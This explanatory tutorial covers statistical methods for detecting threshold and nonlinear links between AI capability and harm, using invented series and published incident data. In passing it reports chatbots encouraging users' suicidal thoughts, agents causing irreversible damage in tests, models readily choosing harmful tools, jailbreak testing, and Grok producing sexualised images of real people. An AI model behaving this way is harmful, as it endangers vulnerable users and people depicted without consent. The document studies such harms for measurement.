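# Detecting threshold and nonlinear relationships between AI capability and harm in trend data

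## The question and the shapes a relationship can take

In a threshold relationship between AI capability and harm, harm stays flat or falls as AI systems improve, then climbs or jumps once they pass some level of capability. To look for one, researchers compare a series of capability measurements with a series of harm measurements. The correlation coefficient, the obvious first statistic to compute, can miss a threshold relationship because it measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, and a threshold relationship does not follow one.

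Suppose an analyst has a capability score and a harm figure for every quarter since 2023, and the coefficient relating them is 0.05. Harm may be unrelated to capability, or it may have fallen in the first half of the record and risen in the second, so that the two trends cancel. The analyst cannot distinguish these cases from the coefficient alone.

### The basic terms

A capability measure is a number used to rank AI systems by what they can do. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

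An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, as defined by the database in question. Definitions differ. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and calls an event that could have led to such harm a "hazard". Under these definitions, it is an incident if police arrest the wrong person after a faulty facial recognition match, but a hazard if an officer notices the false match in time. An analyst who counts only incidents will leave out the second case.

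Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a relative's voice to ask for money. It is harder to count than accidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that attackers do not declare themselves and nobody reports the failed attempts.

Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, such as the number of chatbot conversations. The harm rate is the number of incidents or cases of misuse divided by exposure, such as the number of harmful conversations per thousand conversations.

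Mengesha and colleagues give a case in which the count and the rate of harm move in opposite directions. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them. Their estimates were about 4 million conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them harmful, and about 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them harmful. The number of harmful conversations grew about 1.7-fold while the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. Chatbots also became more capable between those years, so plotting harm against capability gives a rising line if harm is measured by the count and a falling line if it is measured by the rate.

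All of these figures are estimates. The researchers took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, applied it to American users of every chatbot, and combined it with the share of undesired answers in OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. After accounting for the uncertainty in these estimates, their model gave a probability of about 59% that use had grown and the harm rate had fallen.

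### What Pearson's r measures

The correlation coefficient in most common use is Pearson's *r*. Write $x_i$ for capability and $y_i$ for the harm rate in the *i*-th pair of observations, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ for their averages. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For each pair, the top line multiplies the difference between capability and its average by the difference between harm and its average, then adds up the products. A product is positive when capability and harm are both above or both below their averages, and negative when one is above and the other is below. The bottom line rescales the sum so that *r* always falls between -1 and 1, whatever the units. It reaches 1 or -1 only when every point lies on a sloping straight line. A value of 0 means that the best-fitting straight line is flat, but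 the two quantities may still have a nonlinear relationship.

A high *r* does not establish that a relationship is linear either. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, for counts of 149 recorded AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Each count is about 1.55 times the one before, as in exponential growth, yet *r* between year and count is 0.99. Three points are far too few to determine the shape, and the counts are not adjusted for growing use of AI.

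### The candidate shapes

In the table, $x$ is capability, $y$ is the harm rate, and $\tau$ is the capability level at which a threshold occurs. The other letters are positive constants, except that $b$ may be zero or negative in the rows for a kink and a jump. The expression $(x-\tau)_+$ equals $x-\tau$ above the threshold and 0 below it, while $I(x>\tau)$ equals 1 above the threshold and 0 otherwise.

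| Shape | Formula | What it would mean for AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $y = a + bx$ | Each gain in capability adds the same amount of harm |
| Exponential | $y = a\exp(bx)$ | Each gain multiplies harm by the same factor |
| Fall then rise | $y = a\exp(-bx) + c\exp(dx)$ | Better systems make fewer mistakes, and later make new kinds of harm possible |
| Kink | $y = a + bx + c(x-\tau)_+$ | A harmful use becomes practical at $\tau$ and grows with each further gain |
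| Jump | $y = a + bx + c\,I(x>\tau)$ | Harm moves to a higher level at $\tau$ |
| Rise then plateau | $y = L/(1+\exp(-k(x-m)))$ | Harm climbs until something other than capability limits it, such as the number of people who want to commit fraud |

The formula for a fall and then a rise is only one way to write that shape. It adds a falling curve for accidents to a rising curve for misuse, so the total changes direction even though neither part does. An analyst who can separate accidents from misuse may therefore find two simple curves instead of one complicated one.

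*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) provides some evidence for the falling part of the curve. Researchers ran AI agents repeatedly on a set of tasks and counted the tasks on which each model did damage. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks, and each of the four most capable did so on one. The models in between were roughly level, at two or three. The researchers make no causal claim, since the models also differ in training data and in how their developers aligned them. The most capable model still did irreversible damage in about half of its runs on the one task where it did damage. The tests show no rising part, so they support at most the falling half of the curve.

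Curves that change direction also appear elsewhere in language models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes a counting task on which average accuracy first falls and then recovers as models get larger. Accuracy among the successful training runs improved steadily with model size, but the share of runs that succeeded dipped. An average can therefore change direction because the mix of results behind it has changed.

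The standard vocabulary for kinks and jumps comes from statistics. In their paper on *chngpt*, software for fitting threshold models, Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) call a kink a "hinge" if the line is flat before the threshold and "segmented" if it may already slope. In the table's notation, a kink's slope is $b$ below $\tau$ and $b+c$ above it, and the two pieces meet at $\tau$. A jump breaks the line. The two can occur together, so that harm jumps to a new level and then rises faster than before.

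### A true threshold and a steep curve

A true threshold requires a cause that starts operating at a particular level of capability. If a developer lets its agents onto the open internet only after they pass a certain test score, harm from agents on the open internet is zero below that score and can be positive above it. Many apparent thresholds probably have no such cause and are just steep, continuous curves. For example, if an attack requires 20 successful steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%.

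Data often cannot distinguish a steep curve from a jump. In the table's plateau formula, the curve steepens as $k$ grows until it looks like a jump. It covers the middle three quarters of its height, from 12% to 88%, over a capability range of $4/k$. If successive models are further apart than that, at most one can fall on the slope, and a single intermediate value may be noise. If none falls there, a steep curve and a jump fit almost equally well. Fong and colleagues accept that a model with a jump can be a useful approximation to a sudden shift even where the underlying process is smooth.

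In data on 236 mothers with HIV, a hinge model put the threshold at 7.4 on a logarithmic scale of antibody activity. Higher activity was associated with a lower risk of passing the virus to the child only above that level. A smooth curve fitted to the same data was also nonlinear. The 95% confidence interval for the threshold ran from 5.5 to 8.2. Quarterly series on AI since 2023 have perhaps fifteen points, so they can't be expected to locate a threshold precisely.

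The distinction between a steep curve and a true threshold still matters for testing. An attack that succeeds in 1% of attempts will show up in a large enough test, so testing can detect the risk before a steep rise, but it will find nothing before capability reaches a true threshold.

### One total over time, or many models at one time

The pairs that go into *r* can come from a time series or from cross-model data. In a time series, each pair describes one quarter, with the capability of the best systems and the harm rate for AI as a whole. In cross-model data, each pair describes one model, and all the models take the same test at about the same date.

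A time series can help show whether harm has changed as AI advanced, but nearly everything else about AI changed over the same years, including the number of users, press attention and safeguards. A cross-model comparison uses the same test on the same date, which removes differences in use and reporting. It can help show whether today's more capable models behave worse, though different companies trained those models in different ways.

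Much of the published work that correlates capability with safety does so across models. *Safetywashing* (2024) defined a "capabilities correlation" across models to judge whether a safety benchmark actually measures general ability. It uses Spearman's coefficient (*ρ*), which is *r* computed on ranks instead of raw values. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models resort to harmful tools, found a near-zero correlation, with *r* of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between answers from competing models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the readiest to use the tools and Claude was much less ready. This result is a reason for a buyer not to infer safety from capability, but it doesn't show whether harm will rise as the best models improve.

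Cross-model figures also vary with the test and with the choice of models. *HarmProfile* (2026) found a correlation of 0.35 between capability and the harmfulness of what models produced, though a correlation that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the two were unrelated. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports a weak tendency for more capable agents to lose less of their performance when researchers disturbed their environment. Yet two DeepSeek models one point apart on the capability index differed more than tenfold in how much they lost on one benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of -0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, but +0.02 across 18. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

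Psychologists have long had to deal with the difference between comparing individuals and following one individual over time. People who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but a given person who tries to respond faster becomes less accurate. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) use such cases in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* to warn against inferring change over time from a comparison of individuals. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) write in *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* that the two approaches agree only if every individual follows the same statistical model and that model does not change over time. AI systems are unlikely to meet either condition, because developers train them differently and revise the safeguards from one release to the next.

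The analyst also has to choose the horizontal axis. Fong and colleagues distinguish threshold regression, which detects a bend along a predictor such as capability, from change-point analysis, which typically detects a break over time. To attribute a break in March 2025 to capability, for example, the analyst has to rule out whatever else changed that month.

### Why the shape matters, and the order of the work

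If harm follows a straight line, early data can be used to forecast later harm, and the warning is gradual. An exponential curve also gives warning, at least to someone who watches the growth factor as well as the absolute numbers. A kink with a flat start gives no warning, because the term $c(x-\tau)_+$ is zero for every observation below $\tau$. Expected harm there doesn't depend on $\tau$ or $c$, so a record that ends just short of a severe threshold looks the same as one with no threshold ahead. A fall followed by a rise is worse, because before the turn the trend suggests that harm will keep falling.

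Mengesha and colleagues expect that comparing each period with the next will, in principle, catch a worsening trend before harm grows large. This depends on harm worsening over several periods. They note that their method cannot detect a spike that reverses within a single period.

An analysis that takes these possibilities seriously goes in roughly this order:

1. Put the question in words: who is at risk, through what use of AI, of which harm, over what period.
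2. Choose the capability measure and the harm measure before looking at the relation between them. The choice can decide the answer. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable language models made better forecasts under one scoring rule and worse ones under another, on identical outputs.
3. Build both series for the same periods, allow for the reporting lag (the delay between an event and its entry in a database, which makes the latest counts too low), and divide harm by exposure wherever a usable estimate exists.
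4. Plot the harm rate against capability.
5. Compute *r*, together with measures that do not assume a straight line.
6. Fit a straight line, a smooth curve and a threshold model, and compare their errors on data left out of the fit.
7. Check whether the measure itself, or a change in reporting, could have produced the bend.
8. State what the record cannot rule out, including a threshold above the highest capability it covers.

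## Why the correlation can be near zero while harm rises

Harm can rise steeply while its correlation with capability stays near zero. An earlier fall in harm may cancel the rise, too few observations may lie above the threshold where the rise begins, or the data may be noisy or cover too narrow a range of capability. Safeguards can also hide the effect of capability by holding harm flat as systems improve.

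### A fall and a rise that cancel

In an invented record of 12 quarters, capability $x$ rises one point a quarter, from 1 to 12. The harm rate $y$, in incidents per million sessions, is 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 6, 12 and 18. The harm rate falls by one each quarter until the ninth, then more than quadruples over the next three.

Average capability is 6.5 and average harm is 9. Multiplying each quarter's two differences from average and adding the products gives 6. The squared differences add up to 143 for capability and 168 for harm, so

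$$r = \frac{6}{\sqrt{143 \times 168}} = 0.04$$

The numerator of the correlation is small because the last quarter nearly cancels out the earlier ones. In quarter 12, capability is 5.5 above its average and harm is 9 above its average, so their product is 49.5. The products for the other 11 quarters add up to -43.5, which leaves a total of 6. The best-fitting straight line is therefore almost level, and its estimate of harm in quarter 12 is 9.2, about half the actual figure.

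An analyst who recalculated *r* every quarter would have seen this:

| Latest quarter | Harm rate in that quarter | *r* over the record so far |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | -1.00 |
| 10 | 6 | -0.95 |
| 11 | 12 | -0.51 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.04 |

By quarter 11, harm has tripled from its low, yet *r* is still clearly negative, which people usually read as "harm falls as capability grows". By the time *r* reaches zero, harm is 4.5 times its low. The formula weights all quarters equally, so a long decline outweighs a short rise. If harm rose to 24 in a thirteenth quarter, *r* would be 0.37, so the value near zero is only a point that *r* passes as it moves from negative to positive.

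The correlation depends as much on where the record starts as on where it ends. If the analyst's data began in quarter 5, *r* over the remaining eight quarters would be 0.59. Over the last four quarters, it would be 0.98. All of these figures are correct for the quarters they cover, so a coefficient for a curved relationship means little unless the reader knows the range of capability it covers.

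Switching to ranks does not solve the problem, since Spearman's coefficient for the 12 quarters is -0.16. *Safetywashing* uses a rank-based "capabilities correlation" and interprets a low value as a sign that a safety benchmark measures something distinct from general capability, and a negative value as a sign that models become less safe as they become more capable. But a safety score that improved with capability and later worsened could also give a low value.

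In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small invented data sets that show how such summary numbers can mislead. All four have nearly the same averages, variances, correlation (0.82) and best-fitting line. Bowdoin College's *Anscombe's quartet* describes their plots as a noisy straight line, a smooth curve, a straight line with one stray point, and a set with no real relationship apart from one distant point. Anscombe was arguing against the belief, quoted by Scientific American, that "numerical calculations are exact, but graphs are rough". The invented harm series partly shares the weakness of his fourth data set, since removing a single quarter moves *r* from 0.04 to -0.51.

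Correlation coefficients can also change a lot without a bend in the trend, as they did when Wang and colleagues added models to their comparison. The researchers did not add the models in order of capability, so the changes reflect which models they included. A quarterly series is ordered in time, so a steady drift in *r* is a reason to look for a bend.

### Opposite trends in different kinds of harm

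The invented series contains two kinds of harm, system failures and misuse. Failures fall from 12 to 1 as the systems improve. Misuse stays at zero for nine quarters because the systems are too weak to help attackers, and then it climbs.

| Capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
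| Misuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 |

Failures are exactly $13 - x$, so their correlation with capability is -1, while the correlation for misuse is 0.69. The numerators in the correlation formula add up across the two kinds of harm, though the correlations themselves do not. The numerator is -143 for failures and +149 for misuse, which gives the total of 6 found earlier. Capability has a strong relationship with each kind of harm, but the two nearly cancel in the total.

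*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) contrasts incidents caused by a system's limits, such as an autonomous vehicle failing to detect a cyclist, with incidents caused by technical advances, such as more convincing deepfakes. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems appearing most often in incident reports. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined.

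The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify these reports by cause and type of harm. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news coverage. The Initiative reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share with an intentional cause rose every year. This fits the split in the invented series.

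However, these figures are shares of reported incidents, not harm rates, so they don't establish that failures became rarer. Suppose failures stay at 10 a year while misuse incidents rise from 2 to 5, 10 and then 30. The share of failures falls from 83% to 25%, although their number never changes. Because no drop in failures offsets the rise in misuse, the total only rises, and the correlation between capability and total harm would be positive.

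This is a practical concern because, as Booth reports, incidents in the database grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that rate, a category's share of incidents has to fall by more than a third in a year before its count falls. Even then, the harm rate would be unknown because the database does not record how much people used the systems.

The two labels also overlap. In the AI Incident Database's definitions for this classification, an intentional risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which includes programming a system to deceive. "Lack of capability" describes what went wrong with the system. The two shares therefore need not add up to 100%, and one can rise without the other falling.

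Counts by type of harm give somewhat better evidence of opposite trends. According to Booth, reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. But misinformation and discrimination are not the same as failures of weak systems, and an editor at the database attributes part of the overall growth to closer media attention. These data give reasonable support to the rising half of the invented series, but they don't establish the falling half, which remains plausible.

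### What a threshold does to *r*

If harm never falls as capability grows, the population correlation (the value in unlimited data) cannot be negative, and it can be zero only if harm is flat over the whole observed range of capability. So when the relationship only rises, a threshold by itself does not push the correlation to zero or below, though the invented series may suggest that it does.

The proof takes a few lines. Write $f(x)$ for the expected harm at capability $x$, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the same distribution of capability. Then

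$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, f(X)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(X-X')(f(X)-f(X'))\big]$$

If $X$ is the larger of the two, $f(X)$ is at least as large as $f(X')$, so neither difference is negative. If $X$ is the smaller, neither difference is positive. The product inside the brackets is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. This is a case of Chebyshev's inequality. *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality* (Jakubowski, 2020) proves in full generality that the covariance of two non-decreasing functions of the same variable is zero only if one of them is constant.

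The same comparison of pairs explains the correlation of 0.04. The 12 quarters form 66 pairs, and each pair contributes the product of its difference in capability and its difference in harm. The 36 pairs within the first nine quarters total -540, and the 30 pairs that include at least one of the last three quarters total +612, so the two sums nearly cancel. Without the early decline, there would be no negative sum. Misuse alone, which is flat and then rises, has an *r* of 0.69.

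A threshold can still make *r* small if few observations lie above it. Take $n$ evenly spaced capability levels, $1, 2, \dots, n$, and let harm be 0 at all of them except the last $k$, where it is 1. The derivation needs three sums:

- The squared differences from average add up to $n(n^2-1)/12$ for capability.
- For harm they add up to $k(n-k)/n$.
- The last $k$ capability levels are on average $(n-k)/2$ above the overall average, so the products add up to $k(n-k)/2$.

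Putting these into the formula for *r* gives

$$r = \frac{k(n-k)/2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n(n^2-1)}{12}\cdot\dfrac{k(n-k)}{n}}} = \sqrt{\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}}$$

With 100 points, *r* is 0.87 if half of them lie above the threshold, 0.38 if five do, and 0.17 if only one does. In data without noise, *r* depends on how long ago the jump happened but not on its size, so a jump from 1 incident to 2 gives the same *r* as a jump from 1 to 1,000.

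Real data also contain noise, or variation in harm unrelated to capability. Independent noise does not change the population covariance, but it increases the variance of harm, which is in the denominator of the formula for *r*. If the noise has four times the variance that the jump produces, the total variance is five times as large, which multiplies *r* by $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45.

That comparison favors the late jumps. A jump that affects one point in a hundred produces very little variance, so noise with four times that variance is also small. The last column of the table instead uses the same noise in every row, with a standard deviation equal to the height of the jump.

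| Points above the threshold, out of 100 | *r* without noise | *r* with noise at four times the jump's variance | *r* with noise as large as the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Two unrelated series of 100 independent, roughly normal points have a correlation coefficient above 0.20 or below -0.20 about one time in 20. So an analyst could not distinguish any of the noisy values in the two lower rows from zero.

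A jump in the last quarter produces a larger coefficient in a short record, because a single point makes up more of the data. With 12 quarters and a clean jump in the last one, the formula gives 0.48. But chance also produces larger coefficients in short records. For 12 independent points the corresponding limit is about 0.58, and series that drift over time exceed it more often. The usual test of *r* would therefore miss the jump, even though anyone looking at the plot would see it.

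A near-zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence against a recent threshold. A threshold in a relationship that only rises could not produce a clearly negative coefficient in ample data. If the coefficient is clearly negative, either harm must have fallen over part of the capability range, or something else that lowers harm must have grown along with capability.

### A narrow range and noisy measures

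Even a linear relationship gives a small *r* if the systems hardly differ in capability. Suppose *r* is 0.80 over a wide range of capability. If each capability point has the same effect on harm and the noise is unchanged, *r* falls to 0.55 over half that range and to 0.32 over a quarter of it. Comparisons limited to the leading models of a single year are prone to this problem because those models tend to have similar capability scores.

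Wang and colleagues compared models within each of six developers. The correlations between capability and safety were positive for some developers, negative for others, and near zero on average. Each developer contributed only a few models, and some developers' models covered a narrow range, so these results don't show that capability is irrelevant to safety.

The harm measure can lack range as well. When Wang and colleagues tested 22 models with a single jailbreak prompt, a text designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules, 11 refused every request and so received the same perfect score, however different they were. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model with a perfect score and raised the correlation with another test of harmful compliance from 0.50 to 0.72, after adjustment for the models' scores on general-knowledge tests. In incident data, a long run of quarters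 with zero recorded cases likewise hides any differences in underlying risk.

Random measurement error pulls *r* towards zero. Statisticians describe the quality of a measure by its reliability, the share of its variance that reflects real differences. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of } x \times \text{reliability of } y}$$

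With a reliability of 0.9 for capability and 0.4 for harm, the multiplier is 0.6, so the correlation of 0.69 for misuse in the invented series would shrink to about 0.42. Errors that follow a trend can instead raise the correlation or hide a real decline in harm. For example, if journalists report a growing share of incidents each year, recorded harm rises even when actual harm does not.

Test conditions can also add variation unrelated to capability. In *PropensityBench*, researchers gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings about it unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini then chose harmful tools in 59.3% of cases instead of 15.8%. Because the model's capability hadn't changed, a difference this large suggests that differences in safety training could easily hide a modest effect of capability in comparisons between models.

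The design of *PropensityBench* limits what its correlation of about 0.10 can show. The researchers gave every model a safe tool and a harmful tool, and told it that either would complete the task, to separate its willingness to do harm from its ability. A weak model in this test therefore has the same simulated dangerous powers as a strong one. Outside the test, capability affects harm partly by making dangerous actions possible, and the test excludes this effect.

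### Safeguards that grow with capability

If developers strengthen safeguards whenever they release a more capable system, capability and harm could be uncorrelated even though greater capability would otherwise increase harm. A good thermostat produces the same pattern. It keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so someone who compared outdoor and indoor temperatures would find no correlation and might wrongly conclude that cold weather does not cool houses.

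Economists call this argument Friedman's thermostat. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* reproduces the passage in which Milton Friedman compared the US Federal Reserve after about 1985 to a room with a reasonably good thermostat. The point is older than this comparison, and economists first used it against Friedman. Peston (1972), in *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments*, credits John Kareken and Robert Solow with observing that a perfectly successful monetary policy would produce zero correlation between changes in money and economic activity.

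The algebra is short. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) works it out for a house, and it carries over to AI with capability $X$ in place of the outside temperature, safeguards $S$ in place of the cooling system, and harm $H$ in place of the temperature indoors. Suppose each unit of capability adds one unit of harm and each unit of safeguards removes one:

$$H = X - S + \varepsilon_2$$

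Developers aim to keep harm at a tolerable level $h_0$, so they set

$$S = X - h_0 + \varepsilon_1$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is their error in setting the safeguards and $\varepsilon_2$ is everything else that affects harm. Both average zero and are independent of capability and of each other. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$H = h_0 - \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

Safeguards cancel the effect of capability on harm, so the correlation between capability and harm is zero. But if safeguards were held fixed, each additional unit of capability would add one unit of harm.

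*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* proposes measuring the safeguards too and regressing harm on both capability and safeguards. If the control is imperfect, so that $\varepsilon_1$ is not always zero, enough data will reveal their equal and opposite effects. An economist quoted in The American Prospect rejects this kind of solution, using the example of a driver who presses the accelerator just enough to hold a steady speed over hills. He argues that regressing speed on the accelerator and the hills estimates the driver's forecasting errors instead of the real effect of either.

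The disagreement is over why the control deviates from its rule. If the driver's foot slips at random, the slips work like small experiments, and the regression correctly estimates the accelerator's effect. If the driver presses harder because of a headwind that the analyst has not recorded, the accelerator will seem to have less effect than it does. AI developers are probably more like the second driver. They can see attempted misuse on their own platforms and tighten safeguards in response, while outside researchers cannot see the attempts and often cannot see that the safeguards have changed.

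Even random deviations from the rule help only if they are large enough. Suppose the analyst has 15 quarters of data, and the safeguards' deviations are a fifth as large as the fluctuations in harm from other causes. The standard error of each estimated effect is then about 1.4, while the true effects are 1 and -1, so the regression is valid but too imprecise to be useful in practice.

Correlating safeguards directly with harm does not solve this problem. Peston modelled a policymaker who observes a target, such as national output, and sets an instrument, such as public spending, to steady it in the next period. Under the best rule, the instrument is perfectly correlated with the target in the same period, because the policymaker is reacting to it. The instrument takes effect one period later, and its correlation with the target in that period is zero. Under less than ideal rules, the later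 correlation can be positive or negative whether the policy steadies the target or destabilises it. Similarly, if AI safeguards are strongest in the worst quarters, that may only mean that developers reacted to bad quarters, and it doesn't show whether the safeguards worked.

It is uncertain how closely AI fits the thermostat model. Some safeguards respond to harm, but they can arrive late. Booth reports that an update to xAI's chatbot Grok in late December 2025 let users make sexualised images of real women and children, at an estimated 6,700 an hour. After a public outcry, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Safeguards that react this slowly leave a spike in the harm data, so they can't explain a perfectly flat record. Safeguards that developers build in before release could hold harm down more smoothly.

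If safeguards are keeping harm flat, the record provides little evidence of what would happen without them. Suppose that in the model above, harm has stayed at 2 while capability rose to 12, because safeguards offset 10 units. If attackers find a way around all of them, harm rises to 12 immediately, with no change in capability.

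## Building the capability and harm series

Unlike the invented record, real data rarely have one capability score and one harm rate for every quarter. An analyst has to choose a capability measure, decide which AI models it should describe, find a count of harm, and estimate how much people used the systems. Each choice can shift an apparent threshold or create a false one.

### The capability measure

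Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates its Capabilities Index much as an examiner might compare students who sat different papers. The underlying formula assumes that AI model $m$ scores about

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a_b(C_m-D_b))}$$

on benchmark $b$. Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models from different years that took few of the same tests.

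The index has an arbitrary zero point and unit, like the Fahrenheit scale. Changing them does not affect *r*, but percentage comparisons such as "10% more capable" are meaningless. Epoch re-estimates the scores as new results arrive, so an analyst should save a dated copy and use it for the whole record.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in units of time. Its researchers give a model tasks and know how long a skilled person needs for each one, which they call the task's length. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

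This measure is easier to picture than an index score, but it becomes unreliable once a model completes well over half of even the longest tasks, because the 50% point then lies outside the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a model completes 90% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the test. Extending the curve puts the model's 50% horizon at about 170 hours. If it completed 85% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the estimate would be about 2,900 hours. The best models of 2026 have reached this range on METR's current tasks, so the latest values are a poor basis for locating a threshold.

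The two measures also space models differently along the capability axis. METR's horizon has tended to double at regular intervals, while Epoch's index has risen by a roughly steady number of points a year. If harm is proportional to the horizon, it plots as a straight line against hours but as an exponential curve against the index, and the upper end of that curve can look like a threshold. A bend that appears on only one scale is therefore probably a product of that scale. A jump in harm is more robust, because the same models fall above it on any scale that ranks models in the same order.

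Both measures mainly cover work with text and code, but much of the recorded harm involves other kinds of output. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) sorted 499 incidents by what the system produced, and found that 219 involved text, 218 involved images, video or audio, and 62 involved a mixture. For voice-cloning fraud, a test of how often listeners mistake a cloned voice for the real one would be a better capability measure than a general index.

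Such a domain test has to measure a skill involved in the incidents being counted. Most incidents caused by malicious actors in the last three years were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. An analyst who paired a test of hacking skill with the number of these incidents would mostly be comparing hacking skill with fraud.

### Which model, and how long after its release

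The capability series can follow the best model available, the most used model, or the model involved in each incident. The best model suits harms that only the strongest systems make possible, provided the people who might do harm can access it. The most used model suits harms that arise in everyday use, such as bad medical advice.

Incident records often don't identify the model involved, which makes it hard to use that model in the series, even though doing so seems most accurate. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told him that coverage of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicates Meta but doesn't identify the tools the scammers used. The missing cases are likely to include a large share of scams, so dropping them would distort the series.

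Even when the product is named, the analyst may not know which model was involved, since OpenAI has run many models under the name ChatGPT. The analyst then has to infer the version from the date. A known tool may also be far from the frontier. In cases of fake nude images, Li and colleagues found that the identified tools were built on open-source models such as Stable Diffusion. A series based on the best model would link that harm to systems that weren't involved.

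Misuse also takes time to appear after a release. If capability rises by $g$ points a quarter and misuse follows $L$ quarters later, harm will seem to start $gL$ points above the true threshold. For example, if capability rises four points a quarter and misuse lags by three quarters, a threshold at 100 would appear at 112. Pairing each quarter's harm with capability from three quarters earlier corrects the error.

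If capability rises at a constant pace, this shift barely affects *r*, because the shifted scores still rise in a straight line. If capability rises in jumps, the shift can change *r* as well. The right delay differs between harms. Grok users began making sexualised images almost as soon as xAI's update allowed it, whereas a fraud network may need months to rebuild its operation around a new tool. An analyst should set the delay from known cases before fitting any model. Trying all nine delays from zero to eight quarters and reporting only the best result conceals the other eight tests.

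### Where the harm counts come from

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and its editors review them and merge all reports of one event into a single incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the database's current definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system.

There is no settled rule for what counts as a single incident. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 Discord users as one incident, but lists two reported delivery robot crashes into Chicago bus shelters, two days apart, as two. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, which reviews more than 750 incidents, treats some uncertainty in such records as unavoidable. The yearly total is therefore a count of entries that vary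 greatly in how much harm they represent.

Li and colleagues point out that a database of single events will tend to miss harm that accumulates over years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. They also expect underreporting of AI use that people hide at work and of faults that companies find during development, since companies have little incentive to publish those faults. Sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfake impersonations, may be overrepresented.

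The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because software compiles it from news articles. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that the monitor recorded 435 cases in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. That monthly average is nearly as many cases as the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.

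The gap between sources is also wide within a single subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compiled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public collection), and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The paper removed duplicates, so these figures don't show each source's full coverage, but an analyst who switched sources partway through a record could easily create a jump in the series.

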